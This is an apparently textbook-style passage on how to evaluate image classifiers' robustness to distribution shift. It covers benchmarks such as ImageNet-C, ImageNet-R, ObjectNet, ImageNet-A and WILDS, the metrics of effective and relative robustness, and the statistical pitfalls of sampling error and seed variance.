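The model's plain average error is only 45%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops hard corruptions from dominating the average, but it gives more weight to improvements on easy ones. If a method lowers the error by four points at each of the five severities, its corruption error (CE) falls by 20/400, or 5 points, on noise and by 20/250, or 8 points, on brightness.

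To separate corruption robustness from ordinary accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a second score, relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{c,s} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Suppose the clean errors in the example are 24% for the new model and 44% for AlexNet. The relative CE is then (300 − 120)/(400 − 220), or 100%, on noise and (150 − 120)/(250 − 220), also 100%, on brightness. The new model makes a third fewer errors than AlexNet by mCE, yet corruption raises its error rate by exactly as many points as it raises AlexNet's. Similarly, in the real results, mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, but judging by relative mCE, robustness itself declined slightly.

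Small differences in mCE between papers are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an mCE of 76.7 for a standard ResNet-50 with a clean error of 23.9%, while the AugMix comparison reports 80.6 for a standard ResNet-50 with the same clean error. That 3.9-point gap is larger than the 3.5-point improvement from adding Stylized ImageNet to AugMix. A fair test requires running the baseline and the new method through the same code on the same files.

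### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and sculptures. They searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", then Mechanical Turk workers picked the images that showed the right object and graduate students checked the selections. They chose classes that people often draw or model, such as strawberries rather than radiators, and avoided near-identical classes such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, which hardly anyone can tell apart in cartoons.

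ImageNet-R mostly tests whether a classifier can recognize objects without the textures and local patterns of photographs. A plush lighthouse, for example, has roughly the shape of a lighthouse but none of its usual texture. The test only works if the model has not trained on renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues note that one of their models had pre-trained on about a billion Instagram images, which include renditions, so they did not count its better score as evidence that comparable pre-training helps.

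*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch along with a method that discourages a network's early layers from predicting the class from small patches of the image. Wang and colleagues wanted a large test in which colour and texture would be of little use, so they matched the ImageNet validation set's classes and approximate size but used only images that look hand-drawn.

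ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch overlap, so a gain on both is weaker evidence than a gain on two independent sets. ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, but its creators first removed mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class. Those faults remain in ImageNet-Sketch unless the person running the test removes them.

### ObjectNet

In web photographs, chairs usually stand upright in rooms and face the camera. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues removed these regularities in *ObjectNet* by paying people to photograph objects in their own homes. The participants followed randomly drawn instructions on how to turn the object, where to put it and where to take the picture from. The dataset records these three settings for every image, so researchers can check whether a model fails more on, say, unusual rotations than on unusual backgrounds.

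ImageNet models lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, but ObjectNet's three controls don't account for all of that loss. Borji (2020), in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet*, noticed that many ObjectNet pictures show a cluttered scene with several objects, while ImageNet pictures more often show one. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran six models on the boxes alone. Accuracy was about 20 to 30 points higher than on the whole pictures. With one model, accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

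Borji also found some wrong labels, hands covering small objects, and categories that people confuse, such as bath towel and dishrag. He estimated that accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet even with the boxes. ObjectNet is therefore a hard test of pose and background, but the reported drop in accuracy also includes the difficulty of finding the right object. It also covers a limited range of objects, since they had to be common household things that a volunteer could safely pick up and move.

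ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids updating a model on its images for any reason. Each image has a one-pixel red border, which makes copies easier to find in other datasets. Anyone running the test has to remove the border first.

### ImageNet-A and the knee at ResNet-50

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected unaltered photographs that existing classifiers got wrong. They downloaded images for 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and passed them through a filter:

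1. Two ResNet-50s classified ten crops of each image. If either model got any crop right, the image was out.
2. An image was also out if either model gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. No single confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, could appear more than 15 times on the shortlist.
4. Graduate students picked clear images with only one valid class from what was left.

The filter kept only 80 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The models misclassified 8,925, and 1,452 of those were shortlisted. The team estimated that people still classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

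The images in ImageNet-A have little in common except that the two networks misclassified them. In some, the model seems to rely on the background, associating snow with shovels or feeders with hummingbirds. In others it relies on colour or texture, or gives erratic answers, such as "cliff" and "fox squirrel" for a swimming alligator. A better score therefore doesn't show which weakness a method has fixed.

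Using ResNet-50 to filter ImageNet-A also affects the results. When Taori and colleagues plotted many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary images of the same classes, the trend bent at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ordinary images came with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. On shifted test sets without this filtering, the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy was smaller at first but shrank slowly as models improved.

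The bend makes sense given how the test set was built. The filter removed the images ResNet-50 gets right, and weaker networks make many of the same mistakes as ResNet-50. Stronger networks make fewer of those mistakes, so their accuracy recovers quickly. The same thing happened with Swag, a language test filtered against existing models. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and two months later a new model, BERT, reached 86%, slightly above a human expert.

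Gains on ImageNet-A are easy to misread. An eight-point gain may be what any model would get from one more point of ordinary accuracy. Comparing a new ResNet-50 with a standard one can also mislead, because filtering the test images pushed the standard model's accuracy almost to zero. A standard ResNet-50 from another training run would probably make slightly different mistakes, and so score a little higher than the two used for filtering, without being more robust.

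### Planted spurious correlations

It is hard to know how strongly the background predicts the class in photographs from the web. Waterbirds and Spawrious avoid this problem because they were built with a chosen strength of correlation between background and class.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of images in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasting them onto other photographs. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears on each background equally often. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, because a model that relies on the background can have high average accuracy and still fail on waterbirds on land.

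*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) argues that Waterbirds is too easy. A group-reweighting method reaches 90.5% worst-group accuracy on it, and the paper cites work in which balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty. A method's gain may therefore come from handling unequal class sizes rather than from ignoring the background. Barbu and colleagues also note that Caltech-UCSD Birds, from which Waterbirds takes its birds, shares some images with ImageNet, so a network pre-trained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test birds.

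For Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds, and discarded those whose automatic captions did not mention a dog. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in the first training domain are in a desert and 3% are on a beach, while in the second domain the split is 87% to 13%. The other breeds have their own main backgrounds and share the beach. Because the proportions change between domains but the dogs do not, a method that compares domains could in principle learn that the desert is irrelevant. In the test set, all the bulldogs are on a dirt background that appeared with labradors during training. In a harder version, each group of breeds appears with one group of backgrounds in training and with the other group's backgrounds in testing.

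All the breeds are equally common, so class balancing cannot help. However, the pictures are artificial, and the difficulty levels are partly circular. Lynch and colleagues tried different pairings of breeds and backgrounds and labelled them easy, medium or hard according to how well standard training (ERM) did. They give no theoretical reason why one pairing should be harder than another. Because the "hard" splits are by definition those where ERM did badly, other methods have more room to look good on them. This is a much weaker form of the selection used to build ImageNet-A.

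### WILDS

WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, takes its shifts from applications. Each of its datasets comes with its own training images, and the test images come from places or times that the training set leaves out. Three of them matter most for image classification:

- **Camelyon17** contains small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the task is to detect tumour tissue. Training patches come from three hospitals, with a fourth for validation and a fifth for testing. The score is average accuracy.
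- **iWildCam** contains about 203,000 photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, with 182 classes. The test cameras are at locations that do not appear in training. The main score, macro F1, combines missed animals and false detections for each species and then gives every species equal weight, so rare animals count as much as common ones.
- **FMoW** contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use. Training images are from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. The score is accuracy in the worst of five world regions.

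Several things change at once in these datasets, so they do not isolate the cause of a drop in accuracy. Two hospitals can differ in how they stain tissue, which scanner they use and which patients they treat. Two cameras differ in background and in which animals walk past, so covariate shift and label shift occur together. Lynch and colleagues note that FMoW similarly has different class proportions in Africa than elsewhere, in addition to a gap of several years between the training and test data.

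Camelyon17 uses the hospital with the most visually distinctive patches as its test set, so the drop in performance there is probably larger than at a typical new hospital. The 85,000 test patches make the sampling error look tiny, but they all come from that one hospital, so they can't be used to estimate how much results would vary between hospitals.

### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

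Data augmentation remains one of the main approaches to corruption robustness (*Suppress and Diversify*, 2026). Researchers usually try to keep the test fair by removing from training any augmentation that also appears in ImageNet-C, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for AugMix. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that removing these augmentations is not enough to make the test fair.

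In one experiment, CIFAR-10 models were trained with different augmentations, none of which included motion blur, and then tested on motion blur. Colour changes did not help, but geometric changes did. The training scheme overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid copies shifted slightly sideways look very much like motion blur. AugMix blends shifted copies in the same way, which may partly explain why it did so well on motion blur.

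To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues took a network trained with only the default augmentation and looked at its last hidden layer, $\hat f$. They described a transformation $t$ by the average change it makes to that layer's output:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average to the nearest of many sampled augmentations $\mathbb{A}$:

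$$d_{\text{MSD}} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\|$$

They used the nearest sample instead of the average because networks learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

The researchers trained a model with each of the 512 augmentation schemes that can be made by combining nine basic image operations. For 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, the rank correlation between a scheme's distance from the corruption and the model's error on it was above 0.6, so models trained with closer schemes generally had lower error. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

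If similarity explains part of the gains, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. To build ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C, including checkerboard patterns, sparkles and single-frequency noise. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with default augmentation had about the same error on both sets, and they fixed the selection procedure before looking at results for other augmentations. The table gives plain average error, not mCE, and each gain is the baseline's error minus the method's.

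| Augmentation | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C̄ (%) | Gain on C (points) | Gain on C̄ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only (baseline) | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
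| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the image, and DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a network whose internal workings it randomly changes. AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix keeps more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of it, presumably because so much of ImageNet-C resembles noise.

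To check whether the new set was simply harder for any robust model, the researchers tested five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation. They found no consistent drop, and three of the five did better on the new set. This supports the similarity explanation, though the distance measure is imperfect. Stylized ImageNet also lost most of its gain despite looking unlike any of the corruptions, and one supposedly dissimilar corruption, a kind of noise with dark pixels, is conceptually close to impulse noise. DeepAugment's results come from published models with different training settings, so its comparison with the baseline is less exact.

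The averages also depend on which ten corruptions are in the set. Without the dark-pixel noise and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, barely below the baseline's 57.4%. AugMix would still be about three points better than the baseline.

Mintun and colleagues suggest using some corruptions for development and different ones for the final test, as machine learning researchers do with images. ImageNet-C has only 15 corruption types, so a researcher who tunes augmentations against it is tuning on a very small dataset. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied are too similar to the other 15 to solve this problem.

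### Matching the test set to the claim

A gain on one kind of shift is poor evidence of a gain on another. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, DeepAugment with AugMix cut a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R, which has images with unusual textures, from 63.9% to 53.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested augmentation methods on shopfronts from Google StreetView, where they could change the country, year or camera while holding the other two fixed. When models trained on North American shopfronts were tested on French ones, with their unfamiliar architecture, error rates roughly doubled and no augmentation method helped much.

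The choice of test set should start from the claim, which should state what the method is supposed to tolerate and what stays the same. The test set should change that factor and as little else as possible. A second set should produce the same failure by a different process, so that quirks in how one set was built cannot account for the whole gain.

A method meant to handle noise and blur should be tested on ImageNet-C, then ImageNet-C̄, and ideally on some genuinely blurry photographs, such as the 1,000 that Hendrycks and colleagues collected. The next section covers how well synthetic shifts predict natural ones. ImageNet-R suits methods meant to reduce reliance on texture. For reliance on backgrounds, Spawrious lets researchers control the correlation between background and class, and ObjectNet's background records allow a check on real photographs. A test of whether a method works on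 new hospitals or cameras has to hold out whole hospitals or cameras, as WILDS does, and preferably several of them. ImageNet-A doesn't suit any of these claims well, because models misclassify its images for too many different reasons.

Before running anything, researchers should check whether the training data or augmentations resemble the test images, whether the test set's creators selected images using a model like the baseline, and whether there is room to improve. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) reports errors of 17.4% on ImageNet-R and 14.8% on ImageNet-A for models that adapted to the unlabelled test images, against 11.6% for the baseline on clean images. The paper therefore proposes a harder set, and others have since built LAION-C, a corruption set for models pre-trained on web-scale data. The older sets still leave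 a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet plenty of room to improve.

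## Measuring a gain in robustness

Comparing a model's accuracy on a shifted test set with and without a new method can mismeasure the gain in robustness, because most new methods also change accuracy on ordinary images. This standard accuracy is a confounder, since models that have more of it usually do better on shifted images too. Taori and colleagues plotted 78 standard models, none of which used a robustness method, by their accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, and one line accounted for almost all the variation between them. A training recipe that raises standard accuracy by two points will therefore probably raise accuracy on ImageNetV2 as well, even if it does nothing about distribution shift.

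Ranking models by their drop in accuracy under a distribution shift can give the opposite order from ranking them by their accuracy on the shifted data. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is the better choice for the shifted images because it is slightly more accurate on them, even though its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

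The drop is also a flawed measure, because it tends to shrink as standard accuracy rises, even when no robustness method is used. Dividing shifted accuracy by standard accuracy doesn't remove this effect. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) reports that ratio as "effective robustness", and acknowledges that Taori and colleagues use the term for something else. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which definition each one uses.

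### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues compare a model with what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for a model's accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that a typical model has when its standard accuracy is $x$. Effective robustness is the difference between actual and expected shifted accuracy:

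$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

To find $\beta$, they take models trained only on the ImageNet-1k training set with no robustness method, and measure both accuracies on the same classes. They then put both accuracies on a logit scale, where

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and fit a straight line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$. Converting the line back into ordinary accuracy gives

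$$\beta(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+b)}}$$

The logit scale stretches the accuracies near 0% and 100%. A gain from 98% to 99% is about as large on this scale as a gain from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Taori and colleagues chose the scale because it gave the straightest lines. A later section covers why these lines appear and when they fail.

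Robust models must be excluded from the fit. If half the fitted models used data augmentation and it improved robustness, the line would move up towards them and the measured gain would be too small.

Relative robustness is the plain before-and-after comparison. If $f'$ is the model $f$ with a robustness method added, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful method needs both numbers to be positive, because a method can score well on effective robustness while making the model worse. In the ImageNet-R results of Hendrycks and colleagues, adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's error on ordinary images of the same 200 classes from 7.9% to 25.1%, and its error on the renditions from 63.9% to 68.6%. The gap between the two errors shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, the smallest of any model in that comparison. But $\tau$ was −4.7 points, so the standard model would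 have been the better choice for classifying renditions.

When $\tau$ is positive and $\rho$ is about zero, the method has made the model more accurate in general. That can be valuable, but a larger network or a better training schedule might give the same result, so the paper shouldn't credit the method with robustness.

Measuring relative robustness also requires a fair comparison between $f$ and $f'$, including the same settings at test time. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that using higher-resolution test images improved many models' accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. If a new method is tested at a higher resolution than its baseline, it could show a gain that the method didn't cause.

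### A worked example

Suppose that for some shifted test set the standard models fall on the line

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) - 0.5$$

A robustness method moves a model from 76% standard and 66% shifted accuracy to 78% and 69%. All these numbers are invented.

The slope is 1, so the line multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.607. At 78% accuracy the ratio is 78/22, or 3.55. Multiplying by 0.607 gives 2.15, which corresponds to an accuracy of 2.15/3.15, or 68.3%.

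| | Standard accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Predicted by the line (%) | ρ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 76.0 | 66.0 | 65.8 | 0.2 |
| After | 78.0 | 69.0 | 68.3 | 0.7 |

Relative robustness is 3.0 points, which would look respectable in a results table. Effective robustness is only 0.7. The definitions also let us split the gain into two parts:

$$\tau(f') = \underbrace{\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))}_{\text{from higher standard accuracy}} + \underbrace{\rho(f') - \rho(f)}_{\text{from added robustness}}$$

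The line rises by 2.5 points between 76% and 78%, so higher standard accuracy explains 2.5 of the 3.0 points. The remaining half point is the change in $\rho$ rather than its full value, because the original model was already slightly above the line. It's worth reporting $\rho$ for both the baseline and the new model, because otherwise a method can get credit for robustness that its starting model already had.

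Simpler scores make the gain look larger. The drop from standard to shifted accuracy shrinks from 10 points to 9, and the ratio of shifted to standard accuracy rises from 86.8% to 88.5%. But the same rise in standard accuracy would have reduced the drop from 10.2 points to 9.7 for a model exactly on the line.

### Sampling error

Even the 0.7 may be luck. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ images, the usual 95% interval is

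$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 69% accuracy on 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is ±0.9 points. An effective robustness of 0.7 points is within that margin, so this experiment gives no good reason to think the method does anything beyond raising standard accuracy.

This calculation could make the interval too narrow or too wide. It ignores the error in standard accuracy, which also affects $\rho$ because we use standard accuracy to read the prediction off the line. But if the standard models were tested on the same 10,000 images, an unusually hard sample would have lowered both the line and the new model's score, so part of the error cancels. Resampling the images many times, recomputing every model's accuracy and refitting the line each time, gives a better interval.

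Sampling error matters less for $\tau$, because both models classify the same images and most images don't separate them. Suppose that 800 of the 10,000 images are right only with the new method and 500 are right only without it. The difference is 300 images, or 3.0 points, and its 95% interval is about ±0.7. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of images would give ±1.3. McNemar's test uses the same idea, and asks whether a split as uneven as 800 to 500 could plausibly come from tossing a fair coin 1,300 times. (It could not.)

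Detecting small differences in accuracy takes a lot of data. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares three trained models with accuracies of 82.05%, 82.19% and 82.26% on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Even with the paired test, neither of the two better models beat the first by a statistically significant margin. Most shifted test sets have far fewer images.

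The same pairing works for corruptions. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares three test-time adaptation methods with an unadapted model on CIFAR-10-C, and resamples the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. All three methods clearly beat the unadapted model, but their intervals overlap so much that the paper warns against ranking them. The 75 conditions aren't independent, since each corruption appears at five severities, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

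### Uncertainty in the line

$\beta$ is also an estimate. Taori and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of their standard models with replacement, refitted the line to each sample, and plotted the range that contained 95% of the fits. In the worked example, if the intercept were −0.47 instead of −0.5, the line would predict 68.9% and $\rho$ would fall from 0.7 to 0.1. A group that fits its own line to ten or twelve models can easily get the intercept wrong by that much.

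The line also fits standard models more closely on some test sets than on others. Their accuracies on ImageNet explain essentially all the variation in their accuracies on ImageNetV2, 95% of it on ObjectNet, and 83% on YTBB-Robust, a set of 2,530 video frames whose classes match ImageNet's poorly. When standard models are scattered around the line, a new model can be some way above it without being unusual. On ImageNet-A, the trend bends at ResNet-50, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the two sides separately.

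### Differences between training runs

The intervals so far describe particular trained models, but a claim about a method is about what happens when someone trains with it again. Training depends on random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. A number called the seed determines these choices, so changing it gives a different network.

The random seed hardly affects accuracy on ordinary images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a standard deviation of about 0.1 points in ImageNet accuracy across 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their seeds. The paper also covers 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on 300 million images, which had different fine-tuning seeds and starting weights for the last layer. The copies differed much more on some corruptions. The table gives the mean accuracy and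 standard deviation across runs, with corruptions at their highest severity.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (%) | BiT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

If ResNet-50 results on pixelated images have a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 2.4$, or 3.4 points. A five-point gain from one run of each method could therefore plausibly be due to chance. With five runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to 1.5 points, and a five-point gain would be fairly convincing.

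Subtracting the line's prediction doesn't help with this problem. Within each group of copies, the study found no clear correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the corruptions it tested, so a model that does well on pixelated images because of a lucky seed looks just like a robust one. Accuracy on one corruption didn't predict accuracy on another either. This suggests an average over all 15 corruptions should vary less between seeds than the score on any one of them.

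Accuracy under natural shifts also varies between seeds, though less dramatically. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained 1,000 ResNet-18s on ImageNet with identical settings and estimated how much their accuracies would vary if the test sets were infinitely large. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points for ordinary ImageNet images, 0.071 for ImageNetV2 and 0.257 for ImageNet-Sketch. One would therefore expect the best and worst of 50 runs to differ by more than a point on ImageNet-Sketch. The study could not explain why the variance rises with the shift.

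Testing a claimed gain requires several runs of both the baseline and the new method, ideally matched by seed. *Attention Drift Regularization with Adaptive Initialization for Domain-Robust Visual Recognition* (2026) does this on PACS, a dataset of images in four styles. Across 12 matched pairs of runs, its method gained 1.38 points on average, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 2.06. This result is good evidence of positive relative robustness on PACS, though it doesn't separate robustness from ordinary accuracy.

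Many papers don't meet this standard. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86% of medical imaging classification papers had more than a 5% chance of wrongly claiming to outperform a rival method. That estimate left out differences between seeds. When the paper included them, claims of superiority needed stronger evidence.

### Few gains on natural shifts in 2020

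Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used a robustness method, under 213 test conditions. Most of the conditions were corruptions and other synthetic shifts. The natural shifts were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two collections of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. For both video collections, they scored each model on single frames and also on groups of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, counting a group as a mistake if the model got any frame in it wrong.

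Most robustness methods had little or no effective robustness on the natural shifts. The main exception was training on much more data, and even there the gains were small. A very large network trained with the help of 300 million extra images had a $\rho$ of 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, which reduced its drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model trained on the same extra images had a $\rho$ of −0.23. (Whether extra data makes a model robust or simply makes the test images familiar is the subject of the next section.)

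Taori and colleagues also shrank the ImageNet training set, by factors of up to 32, to see whether effective robustness on ImageNetV2 would fall. Accuracy went down, but the models stayed on the line, so effective robustness did not fall. Cutting the number of classes had the same result. So if extra data does help, it's probably because the data is more varied or because the benefit appears only at a larger scale.

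Adversarially trained models were an exception on the neighbouring-frames tests, and their results show why $\tau$ is needed. Among variants of ResNet-50, their effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid-Robust averaged 4.3 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. Their predictions were steadier from frame to frame but wrong more often.

The finding by Taori and colleagues that attracted most attention was the weak correlation between robustness to synthetic shifts and effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the non-standard models, it was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. A method's success on ImageNet-C was therefore weak evidence that it would do better than expected on ImageNetV2.

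One of their models was a ResNet-50 trained directly on four of ImageNet-C's corruptions (Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression). Its effective robustness was 13.3 points on ImageNet-C but 0.05 points on ImageNetV2, and its standard accuracy was about three points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50.

A few individual corruptions looked more promising than the average. Robustness to brightness changes, for example, had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had a $\rho$ of −0.28 on ImageNetV2, so this training doesn't produce whatever makes some models good at both. The correlation fell to 0.34 when the researchers applied the brightness change in memory instead of using ImageNet-C's saved JPEG files, so the file format affected the result.

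Djolonga and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time from 39 models and 23 robustness scores. They tested how much adding a robustness score to ImageNet accuracy helped to tell 12 families of models apart. Most scores helped little, and the most helpful came from new datasets or video rather than from altered ImageNet images. They were more optimistic about scale. When they pre-trained a large network on 13 million images instead of one million, and for ten times as many steps, its error on the shifted test sets mostly fell by 20% to 30%, while it improved much less on ImageNet itself.

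### The opposing result

Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly disagreed in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. Their best evidence is a ResNet-50 that gained 10.7 points on ImageNet-R when trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Its error on ordinary images of the same classes was 8.0%, against 7.9% for the standard model, so better standard accuracy could not explain the gain.

They also tested models on their 1,000 blurry photographs, and every kind of method that helped on ImageNet-C helped there too. With so few images, the interval for a single model is up to ±3 points, so the results are better evidence of the general direction than of the size of any one gain. Still, the experiment directly tested whether artificial blur can stand in for real blur, and found that it can. They called the results "a resounding validation of using synthetic benchmarks to measure model robustness."

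That claim is stronger than their own data support, as their tests on StreetView shopfronts show. The training images for those tests came from North America. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50s.

| Training method | ImageNet, 200 classes (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Shopfronts, North America (%) | Shopfronts, France (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
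| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |

DeepAugment gained 6.1 points on renditions and lost 2.4 on French shopfronts. AugMix did slightly better than the standard model in France, but also in North America. The pattern was similar on clothing photographs in which the researchers changed the size, viewpoint, zoom or occlusion of the items. Most methods raised the score under these shifts by a point or two and raised the ordinary score by about as much.

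### How far the choice of natural shift explains the dispute

Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their comparison. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on a large ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 on a ResNet-50. So nearly all of the gain that Hendrycks and colleagues reported remains after correcting for standard accuracy. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the same models had no effective robustness.

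The two groups therefore agree about what this method does. They disagreed largely because one had drawn its conclusion from ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and video, and the other had relied mainly on renditions and blur. The correlations from the larger comparison differ between natural shifts in the same way:

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
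|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | 0.30 |

A plausible explanation is that synthetic training helps when the natural shift changes the same things as the alterations. Renditions and blur change textures and fine detail, which most augmentations also disturb. Video frames are often blurred and compressed, and the ResNet-50 trained on four corruptions had an effective robustness of 4.8 points on YTBB-Robust, though it showed no benefit on ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 mostly changes which photographs were selected. ObjectNet changes pose and background, and training on noise or blur does not teach a network what a chair looks like from behind.

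The correlation also depends on which models are included. The 0.35 for ImageNet-R includes adversarially trained models and models trained with extra data. Among the remaining robustness methods, mostly augmentations and architecture changes, the correlation is 0.76. ImageNet-C is thus a fairly good guide to how augmentation methods compare on renditions, but a poor one for comparing augmentation with other approaches. Some adversarially trained models did well on ImageNet-R by both measures. One that also removes noise from its internal features had a $\rho$ of 22.7 points and a $\tau$ of 5.7, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 4.7 points there.

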